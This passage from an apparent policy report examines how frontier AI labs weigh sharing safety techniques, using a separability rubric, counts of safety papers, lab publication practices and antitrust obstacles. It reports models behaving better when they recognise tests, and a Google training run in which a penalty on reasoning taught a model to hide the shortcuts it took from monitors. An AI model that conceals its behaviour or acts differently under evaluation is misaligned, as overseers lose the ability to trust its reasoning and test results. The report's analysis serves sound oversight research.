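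Adding the scores also gives 7 to three techniques that call for different decisions. OpenAI would have a commercial reason to withhold its deliberative alignment examples. Anthropic gives away little with its classifiers, but many outsiders would struggle to run them. RLHF has neither problem. A lab that saw only the total would not know whether to remove details from a publication or help outsiders use the technique.

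The case for the third rule is therefore strong, but the rule doesn't always produce a ranking. Deliberative alignment at level 4 is easier to use than the classifiers but also reveals more, and the rule doesn't specify which difference matters more. A lab that needs a review order could sort its techniques by exposure first, because it can improve a technique's portability later but can't take back a publication.

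The rule also leaves capability spillover out of the final pair, although a gain in capability can harm the public even if no lab improves its position relative to another. An assessor should report a capability score of 2 or 3 next to the pair, as a separate reason for caution.

### Splitting deliberative alignment

OpenAI published deliberative alignment as an outline (level 2) and kept the safety rules and training examples private. Rescoring the technique at that level shows what the company gained by publishing only part of it.

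| Criterion | Level 4 | Level 2 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | |
| Scale | 0 | 1 | Outsiders need a strong open-weight model to write examples |
| Data | 0 | 1 | Outsiders have to write their own rules and examples |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 1 | |
| Capability spillover | 2 | 0 | The outline contains none of the model's reasoning |
| Product-quality spillover | 1 | 1 | |
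| Rival uplift | 2 | 0 | Rivals can already do what the outline describes |
| **Portability and exposure** | **1 and 2** | **1 and 0** | |

The exposure score falls from 2 to 0 and the portability score does not change. Outsiders have more work to do at level 2, but Wang and colleagues showed that it is feasible. The sum falls only from 7 to 5 because two dependence scores rise, so it understates the improvement.

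OpenAI later released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose safety training used deliberative alignment, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). Anyone can therefore study a model trained with the method (level 5), although the training examples (level 4) remain private. Outsiders could probably also use the model to write new examples, which would make OpenAI's own a little less valuable.

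Splitting a technique into public and private parts works only if the public part still contains what makes the technique effective. If Anthropic had published its method for training on reasons but left out the final rewrite by Claude, outsiders would have received a procedure with almost none of the benefit. Before publishing a reduced version, a lab should test it and report the result.

### Overlapping criteria, disagreement and age

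Several criteria overlap, so adding the scores counts some facts twice, which can reverse a ranking. The models with the most closely guarded weights are also the largest, so a technique that needs one may score 3 for both weights and scale. Similarly, a large gain in product quality is one of the main reasons a rival would benefit. Without the two spillover scores, the sum for RLHF drops from 7 to 3, the lowest of the six, while the classifiers stay at 7. Taking the worst of the four dependence scores avoids double counting within portability, because two scores of 3 for the same reason give the same result as one.

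However, the worst-score method is more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the right score is 1 on all four dependence criteria, and a scorer has a 20% chance of rating each one too high. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the portability score will usually be too high. If several people score independently and the assessor uses the median for each criterion, the chance falls to 36% with three people and 21% with five. A single person's scores, including the ones above, are best treated as a first draft.

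Scorers may also disagree because they are scoring different things. One person might picture a single sparse autoencoder on one layer of a small model, which a student could train, and give it 1 for infrastructure. Another might picture a complete set of autoencoders and give it 2. An average of 1.5 would describe neither case. Scorers can avoid this by writing down the version of the technique, the disclosure level and the kind of outsider before they start.

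The judge's competence also matters. Kissane and colleagues compared judges and found large differences in how well the models could spot an audit. Written reasons help because a third person can check whether a score of 3 is based on a fact about the technique or on a misunderstanding. Petri's judge has to give reasons for the same purpose.

Scores also go out of date, sometimes within months. When OpenAI published its outline in December 2024, outsiders had no public set of rules and examples to start from, and no open-weight reasoning model as strong as DeepSeek-R1, which came out the following month. So a careful scorer would have given the outline at least 2 for data. By April 2025, Wang and colleagues had built a substitute, which lowered the score to 1. The exposure score for RLHF has fallen further, from what in hindsight would have been 3 just before ChatGPT came out to 0 now.

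Better models can also raise a score. Some of them behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which makes an audit in an invented setting less informative. Changes to Petri's scenarios and a filter for unrealistic details cut such recognition by a median of 47.3% among Claude models, but much of it remained. If models keep getting better at spotting tests, internal sessions and prompts will become more valuable to auditors, and Petri's data score will rise. Every score therefore needs a date, and a new open-weight model or a new generation of frontier models is a good reason to score techniques again.

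### Labs that score their own work

The lab that developed a technique knows the most about it, but may also gain from calling it inseparable, because a high score gives the lab a respectable reason to keep a commercial advantage. A lab can score a technique too high without being dishonest. If it sincerely overestimates its lead, as some of the self-driving car staff interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues probably did, it will also overestimate how much the technique would help rivals.

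Anthropic faced a related conflict of interest with its tool Petri. In the 2025 pilot, Petri rated Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the lowest-risk of 14 models, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Readers had no easy way to rule out bias in the tool, though the result may well have been right. Anthropic itself warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often raised the possibility that it was being tested, which complicated the comparison.

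Version 2.0 used auditors from two companies and judges from three. Each target went through 181 scenarios with both auditors, and all three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about equally well. This result is harder to attribute to one company's preferences than the pilot's, but it doesn't settle whether the pilot was biased, because the pilot tested different models.

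In May 2026, Anthropic transferred development of its AI test tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted others to see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with a team at the British AI Security Institute.

Scorers from several organisations would also help with the separability rubric, though more with portability than with exposure. Outsiders can test a portability score by trying the technique on open-weight models. If a lab says nobody else could use its method and a university group gets it working in a month, the score was wrong. Exposure depends on how far ahead the lab is, which outsiders can't see. This is another reason to score the two separately, because a combined score would let an unverifiable claim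 about competitors outweigh a portability result that anyone can check.

The best available scorer for exposure is probably an organization that sees confidential material from several labs, such as a government institute. The lab would privately submit its score and reasons, and the institute could say whether competitors already had an equivalent without naming them. That answer would still reveal something about the competitors, so they would have to agree to the arrangement first.

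A lab can also record its exposure scores as forecasts and check them later. A rival uplift of 3 usually means that competitors would need a year or more to find the technique. If one of them publishes an equivalent after two months, the forecast was wrong, and a lab that repeatedly makes this mistake should lower its other scores. Some forecasts would look more accurate than they were, because competitors also keep their discoveries secret.

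## What frontier labs publish and what they withhold

An assessor judging how much a safety technique would help rivals needs to know what the labs have already made public. Papers are easy to count, and researchers have counted them several times since 2024. Outsiders have to use staff accounts, press reports and gaps in the labs' own documents to infer what the labs withhold.

### Eighty papers from three labs

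Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included technical work that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They read through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for relevant titles whose first author worked at one of the three labs. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fit it best:

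| Area | Aim of the work | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences even when people struggle to judge the answers | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
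| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce a model's attempts to gain influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Make models report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build models that misbehave on purpose, to test remedies on them | 1 | 1% |
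| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems that interact | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do if it worked against its developer | 0 | 0% |

Besides ordinary RLHF, the largest category includes using AI models as raters, debate between models, and iterated distillation and amplification. In that last proposal, a person works with many copies of a trusted model, and a more powerful model learns to imitate the whole team.

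The count excludes unpublished research and work that labs released in other forms, such as blog posts. Each paper accounts for more than one percentage point, so the figures for the smaller categories are also fragile. The first version missed some relevant papers because of an error in the code, which Delaney and colleagues corrected in September 2024.

Some of the zeros are now out of date. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the company's latest flagship model, lists a section on AI control in its table of contents. This shows that Google now works on the subject, but we can't tell from the listing how much research it has published.

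### Reasons to do safety research

Because some research never appears in public, Delaney and colleagues also asked which areas the companies had reasons to work on, whatever they published. They considered three incentives:

- **Reputation.** A company with a good safety record probably finds it easier to attract customers and staff, and a serious accident could ruin that record. RLHF helps here because it makes chatbots less likely to offend people. Debate was still too undeveloped to protect the reputation of any current product.
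- **Regulation.** A company may need the research to comply with the law. Many jurisdictions were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable, for example, and the work needed to meet those rules might also help prevent accidents.
- **Usefulness.** Some safety research makes products better, as RLHF did.

The analysis left out the values of founders and employees for two reasons. Reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for all three labs when they began, but it was unclear how that would affect the choice between, say, interpretability and robustness. The companies might also become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grew.

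Delaney and colleagues identified three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect companies' incentives to become much stronger: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought these areas might progress slowly without outside money or effort. This forecast is about how much research companies will do, so a later count of publications can test it only indirectly.

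Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, while some robustness research could show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. A small number of published robustness papers is therefore weaker evidence that labs are neglecting the area than a small number of interpretability papers would be.

### Later and larger counts

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered more organisations and defined safety more broadly. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (the same three labs plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Their definition includes policy research and studies of products already in use, both of which Delaney and colleagues excluded.

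The companies had authors on 383 of the safety papers and the universities on 795. For other generative AI research, the figures were 2,157 and 6,104. These must exclude the safety papers for the counts to match the total of 9,439. On that reading, safety made up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The university share was also low, at 6%, so the corporate figure alone is not enough to show that companies are hiding what they know about these subjects.

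Strauss and colleagues also left system cards out of their count, although these reports, which labs publish alongside new models, contain many safety results. They did not collect papers from Meta's website by hand, so they probably underestimated the companies' influence.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure how the share of safety work changes over time. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, and used a Google model to classify each as safety work or not from its title. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic.

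The decline at Anthropic may come from how Finke collected the data. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the count had missed. Finke agreed that he would probably need a second version. He had already warned that a front-page blog post and an entry in a paper index are not comparable.

Another commenter pointed out that the safety share of a lab's publications depends heavily on what else it chooses to publish. Labs rarely publish research that improves their frontier models, though Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated scientific work. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others in one year. If it produces the same number of each the next year but withholds 60 of the others for commercial reasons, its safety share rises from 20% to 50%. The commenter thought that the share of all work on frontier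 language models that goes to safety matters more, but that it can't be calculated from public data.

Conference records avoid the problem of company blogs because independent reviewers choose the papers. The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. An AI model read every title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety research. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

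Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only nine were about control and five about model organisms. Much of the safety work that appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports or blog posts is not presented at conferences, so these small numbers do not show that control and model organisms are neglected.

Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three labs contributed to at most about a tenth of the total. They led fewer papers than they contributed to. Google DeepMind led 42, so a count based on first authors, like the preprint search by Delaney and colleagues, would miss more than half of its 107.

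| Count | Period | What it covers | Safety papers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | Technical safety papers from three labs | 80 | Blog posts, many papers led by outsiders |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities | 1,178 of 9,439 | System cards, papers on Meta's website |
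| Finke | 2016 to 2025 | 378 posts and papers from three labs | Estimates a trend | Anthropic's alignment site, details not in the title |
| Conference papers | 2019 to 2026 | Three machine-learning conferences | 2,328 of 55,794 | Preprints, workshop papers, blog posts |

Counts of safety papers can differ severalfold depending on how safety is defined. Google (2025) counted more than 300 of its own papers on "AI responsibility and safety topics", nearly four times as many as Delaney and colleagues found at three labs combined. Google's figure isn't limited to the 31 months that Delaney and colleagues covered, and "responsibility" includes subjects they left out.

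A larger gap in all these counts is that nobody outside a lab knows how many safety projects it completed but never published, so a lab with ten papers may have done ten projects or a hundred.

### Models, tools and access

Labs also share safety work by releasing models and tools or by giving researchers access. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list last updated in January 2025, records what six companies had done:

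- Google DeepMind had released its open-weight Gemma models, sparse autoencoders for interpreting them, and some of its tests for dangerous abilities.
- OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune some of its models and gave a few safety researchers GPT-4 before its release.
- Anthropic had supported the creation of safety tests and given some researchers free use of its models, but allowed fine-tuning or deeper access in only one case.
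- Meta had released the weights of its Llama models.
- Microsoft and xAI had done nothing that qualified.

Since the list was compiled, Anthropic has released Petri and OpenAI has released open-weight models. The list's entries still show that counting papers can misrepresent how much a lab helps outside researchers, because one set of model weights may help them more than several papers.

Companies have also become more willing to publish their safety policies. A frontier safety framework explains how a company will identify and manage severe risks from its models. The number of companies with one more than doubled during 2025 to at least 12, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). A framework commits a company to certain tests and safeguards but need not explain how the safeguards work.

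### Publication rules and staff accounts

In the clearest report of a rule against publishing, the Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the lab had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival products in capability or safety. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises the article.

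The article doesn't establish how many safety papers the rule delayed, and a six-month embargo does less harm than a permanent ban. But Finke provides some support for the report, since safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind seemed to have more trouble than others getting permission to publish.

Accounts of how much safety work OpenAI publishes appear to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published" and that OpenAI should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future).

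Both could be right, because they were describing different work. French-Owen said most of the safety effort he saw went into practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model. Engineers can build many safeguards against these problems without writing a paper. Research on existential risk is a smaller field and more likely to produce papers.

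Some researchers also report pressure not to publish. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao said he had not felt such pressure but warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring it. A former policy researcher told the essay's author that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution.

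A former member of OpenAI's technical staff gave a more favourable account of the Superalignment team, saying it had mostly been free to publish. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people until OpenAI disbanded it. The same person said breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help labs in the same city learn of each other's discoveries. If so, rivals know more than publication records show.

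Anthropic's staff described the most permissive policy. In late 2023, a prominent member of its technical staff told the author that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but did not publish everything. The author had the impression that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits of publication against commercial losses and the risk of misuse, and leaned towards publishing. More recently, a lead researcher there said that staff were "generally very free to publish things". Teams still had to decide whether a result was useful enough to justify writing it up.

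These accounts are good evidence that all three labs keep some safety research internal, but poor evidence for ranking the labs. They come from a few people, several of them anonymous, and none is more recent than 2025. The Anthropic researchers still worked there when they spoke, while several of OpenAI's critics had left. That difference alone could make Anthropic look more open.

Labs also withhold material that they would never submit as a paper. Strauss and colleagues list user conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms used for fine-tuning, and the results of internal tests. Without these, it is nearly impossible for independent researchers to check a company's safety claims. Brundage (2026) similarly concluded that people outside the leading developers have no dependable means of checking what those companies claim about safety and security.

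### Techniques that labs name but do not describe

Reports on individual models often name a technique without giving enough detail for anyone to repeat it. Google's 2025 *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "safety filtering" of the training data and "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The first is a safety technique and the second is mainly a way to make the model more capable, but the descriptions are about equally vague, and a competitor would learn from them only that both techniques exist.

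Model reports have since become longer, but much of the extra space goes to test results. The report on Gemini 4 Argon has more than 90 pages, of which about five, starting on page 8, cover safety and security mitigations. The section on model training takes up about one of those five, which is enough to outline a training method but not to give a full recipe.

Security can justify withholding some details, such as those Anthropic left out of its first paper on constitutional classifiers. Google disclosed little about its filter in the Deep Think model card, and readers can't tell whether it had a similar reason.

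Labs may also publish reports late. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although the company had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release, but the public did not know the results.

### A penalty applied by accident

Labs sometimes publish findings that make their own training look bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its chain of thought as well, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

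Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone monitoring only the written reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other developers can use this disclosure without Google's code or data. They can check whether their own penalties reach the chain of thought, and treat a sudden drop in how often a model openly discusses shortcuts as a possible warning sign. Google revealed little beyond the fact that it penalises shortcuts and once made an error doing so.

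The case also counts somewhat against the Financial Times report, because Google published something unflattering about its own training. But it is only one case, and it supports a policy that Google wanted to defend. Publishing a mistake that made the released product look unsafe would be stronger evidence of the company's openness.

### Sharing between labs

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

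The two companies shared access and results. Neither had to hand over its weights or explain its training, and each could keep the details of its testing methods private. A lab could therefore learn that its model had a weakness without learning how the other lab had avoided it.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to share information about safety. In March 2025, the four companies signed an agreement to tell each other about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". The capabilities of concern include models' ability to act autonomously. *On closed-door AI safety research* welcomes the agreement but notes that, judging by public information, it doesn't cover methods for dealing with these dangers, such as alignment techniques. A member might therefore warn the others about a new kind of attack but keep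 its defence private. It is also unclear how binding the agreement is.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began planning an organisation to set common safety standards. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on this with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an American body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release.

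Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The three companies then decided to create a body without the government, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

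The public details come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to the news outlet The Information. In a Chinese-language summary of that reporting, Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions:

- supporting tests of models by outside organisations before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
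- accrediting independent auditors.

None of these would directly require a lab to share its safety techniques with another. The authority could still make techniques easier to compare, because common tests would show which lab's safeguards work best. An incident report might also reveal which safeguard failed, if the rules require enough detail.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models, but some members doubted that it has the resources for increasingly complex testing. The group had not decided on membership either. It expected the first round of assessments to exclude Meta and many developers of open-weight models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

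Some competitors object to letting the largest labs write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he did not oppose safeguards and that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Information sharing raises the same concern if members of the authority learn about each other's incidents and test results while smaller developers learn nothing.

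The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late September, the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, and nobody had yet approached some of them. Stan found no public details then of how the authority would enforce its standards. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch.

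## Whether the criteria predict what labs share

If labs weigh what others would gain from a safety technique against what they themselves would lose, they should share separable techniques more readily than inseparable ones. Parts of the published record fit this prediction. But from 2022 to 2024, the three leading labs published most in the area that had helped their products most.

### What each criterion predicts

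The predictions below are inferences from the criteria, and they assume that a lab acts in its commercial interest.

| Criterion | What a high score predicts |
|---|---|
| Frontier weights | Less sharing, because rival labs can use the technique but few academics can improve it |
| Scale | Less sharing, for the same reason |
| Proprietary data | The lab publishes the method and keeps the data |
| Infrastructure | The lab publishes the method and keeps the code |
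| Capability spillover | The lab publishes the finding or an outline at most |
| Product-quality spillover | Less sharing, unless rivals already have an equivalent |
| Rival uplift | Less sharing, or a delay until rivals catch up |

Of the two parts of separability, exposure predicts what labs share more clearly than portability does. Poor portability makes publication less useful to outsiders but can also make it safer for the lab. In the extreme case, a technique works only with one lab's weights, so publishing its details would help nobody and do the lab almost no harm.

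Research on other industries supports some of these predictions. Rotolo and colleagues report that firms are more likely to publish when little of their knowledge leaks to others and they can protect the profits from that knowledge. This fits a lab that publishes a method but keeps the data behind it private. Firms are also more likely to publish when other companies' products could replace their own. That resembles the prediction for rival uplift, although a competing product differs from an equivalent technique.

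### The case of human feedback

Work on human feedback is the hardest case for the criteria. It accounted for 31 of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found, more than any other area. Just before ChatGPT came out, RLHF would have scored 3, the maximum, for both product-quality spillover and rival uplift. The criteria therefore predict that labs would publish little about it.

Some of the 31 papers are consistent with the criteria because they cover methods, such as debate, that could not yet help any product.

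Labs may also have published outlines and kept the full recipes private. This explanation fits some later work, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment and the labs' character training, but not the most important early paper. Ouyang and colleagues gave the training objective for InstructGPT, the number of prompts at each step and an account of the contractors' work, which is close to a full recipe. Someone could check this explanation for the whole area in a few days by reading the 31 papers and recording a disclosure level for each.

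Another possibility is that labs published more freely then. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on "strategic" papers became public only in 2025. OpenAI may also have underestimated RLHF in early 2022, since even Christiano, who helped invent it, later argued that it mattered little to the bottom line. A lab that underestimates a technique will publish it, whatever score it deserves in hindsight. This defence of the criteria is fair, but it could excuse any failed prediction unless someone records the lab's estimate in advance. If labs did become more secretive, papers on human feedback should have become scarcer relative to papers on interpretability after ChatGPT's success, but a single total for 31 months can't show whether they did.

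The criteria may be wrong about how labs behave, but the counts can't establish that either. Labs had commercial reasons to do more research on human feedback than on interpretability, so they could have both published and withheld more of it. The table shows two invented histories that would produce the same published record.

| | Human feedback | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 31 | 19 |
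| Share published, if labs completed 100 and 20 projects | 31% | 95% |
| Share published, if labs completed 40 projects in each area | 78% | 48% |

The criteria are right in the first history and wrong in the second.

### Work that outsiders never see

Neither history includes the number of projects the labs completed. In the comments on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, its author, Finke, said he would have expected outsiders to see at least the successful results after about six months. A commenter replied that labs rarely share work that improves their frontier models.

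The same commenter added that many labs are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work. If that is true, it counts against the criteria, because it means labs publish safety research more readily than other research of similar commercial value. The commenter gave no figures or examples, so the remark is weak evidence.

Low paper counts are as ambiguous as high ones. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control. The labs had probably done little such work, though they might have withheld it. A lab could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing how many safety projects it completed in each area, without naming the projects. Rivals would learn roughly where the lab puts its effort but nothing about its methods.

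### Where the record fits

Interpretability fits the criteria well. Sparse autoencoders score 0 for rival uplift, and labs have published many interpretability papers and released trained tools. But a lab that cared only about recruitment would probably share this work too, since interpretability is the largest safety subject at the main machine-learning conferences. So would a lab that cared only about preventing misuse, because most interpretability papers are of little use to attackers.

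The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 are another apparent success for the criteria, since each company could keep its methods private. The tests used only models that were already public, which the criteria can also explain, because access to an unreleased model would show a competitor how far the lab had got. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests instead that the companies may have feared regulators' attention if they worked together on unreleased models.

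Deliberative alignment is better evidence, because OpenAI published the outline of a single technique and kept the training examples private, which is roughly the split the criteria imply. The effort of writing up the work does not explain why OpenAI withheld the examples, since they already existed. Fear of misuse might explain why OpenAI kept its detailed safety rules private, but Anthropic published the rules for its own weapons classifiers. This is still only one case, and the scores were assigned after OpenAI made the decision they are supposed to predict.

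Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think fits less well, since it is as vague about its safety filter as about its new training techniques. The criteria predict more detail about the filter, because Google could have outlined it without revealing which data it used. Perhaps Google didn't think an outline belonged in a model card.

### Other reasons to publish or withhold

Several other causes could produce much of the same record. Each also predicts something that separability does not.

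| Cause | What it predicts | What would tell it apart from separability |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of writing up | Labs leave even harmless work unpublished | Publication rises when staff get time to write or can post short notes |
| Recruitment and reputation | Labs publish what researchers admire, even at some commercial cost | Publication in a field rises when a lab is hiring in it |
| Fear of bad publicity | Labs withhold embarrassing results that reveal no methods | Labs publish good results from a test more often than bad ones |
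| Danger of misuse | Labs withhold a technique even if every rival has it | Labs share it privately with governments or other labs |
| Staff values | Labs with similar products publish different amounts | A lab's habits change when its leaders or researchers leave |
| Antitrust law | Labs avoid private exchanges but still publish | Private exchanges increase when the legal risk falls |

The benefit to recruitment may outweigh a real commercial loss from publishing. About a third of the studies that Rotolo and colleagues reviewed discuss recruitment as a reason to publish. Among them, Stern found that firms more oriented towards science offered postdoctoral biologists lower pay, which suggests that some researchers give up income to keep taking part in science. Sauermann and Roach found that firms probably have to pay researchers extra if they forbid them to publish, and that this "price of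 publishing" is higher for people who trained at highly ranked institutions. Frontier labs compete for these people. A lab might therefore publish a valuable technique because the higher salaries and departures that secrecy would cause would outweigh the commercial loss.

Concerns about bad publicity and about helping rivals are hard to separate in the Financial Times report on Google DeepMind, because the former researchers described both. A paper that showed a weakness in Gemini without explaining any method would distinguish the two, since only fear of bad publicity would keep it private. Google published something close to this in its account of the misapplied training penalty.

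Staff values mainly explain differences between labs. Rotolo and colleagues cite work by Ding, who found that firms with academics among their founders are more likely to publish. But a lab's values change little from month to month, so if it publishes one technique in March and withholds another in April, the reason is more likely to be something about the techniques. Comparing techniques within a single lab is therefore the fairest way to judge the criteria.

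### Antitrust law

Antitrust law protects competition between companies, and it could stop labs from sharing even when they want to. The main American provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A pact to pause AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic violation.

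Good intentions may do little to protect AI companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on such cooperation. One expert warned that a Supreme Court precedent arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

Exchanging information about AI security is probably legal in many cases, but uncertainty can still deter it. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly. Federal agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry group, testified that its members had been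 cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another company's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it.

That article comes from writers who helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in showing that antitrust is a central obstacle. But the labs' concern predates the bill. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

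Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, and a lab that publishes a paper on its own initiative has made no agreement with a competitor. The law should therefore discourage private exchanges between labs much more than publication. It is a poor explanation for why a lab leaves a technique unpublished, but a plausible one for why labs discuss only a narrow range of subjects with each other.

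Public statements still carry some legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that every factual source in the complaint is a press report or a named executive's public statement. The complaint treats an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. The case is about slower development rather than shared techniques, but a cautious lawyer might now object to a paper that openly invites rivals to publish in return.

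### Proposed remedies and OpenAI's position

The simplest remedy is guidance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. They could issue new guidelines or answer questions about particular projects. Just Security objects that such answers often take months and that guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits. Congress could also extend a law on joint research that guarantees courts will apply the rule of reason and limits the damages a company might owe. Felstead points out that this law does not cover agreements to restrict output.

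A third remedy is an exemption like the one Congress created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed one in July 2026 in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies exchange information and assistance on dangers the bill lists, including AI-assisted weapons and the loss of human control over an AI system. The companies would have to act in good faith and almost exclusively to reduce those dangers, and they would have to prove this if sued.

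The bill also requires a company that receives information to limit its use for other purposes. This is easy with a report of a new attack but difficult with a training method that improves the whole product. On this reading, the exemption would work best for highly separable techniques and worst for methods like RLHF, which labs already have the strongest commercial reasons to withhold.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. According to the article, any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

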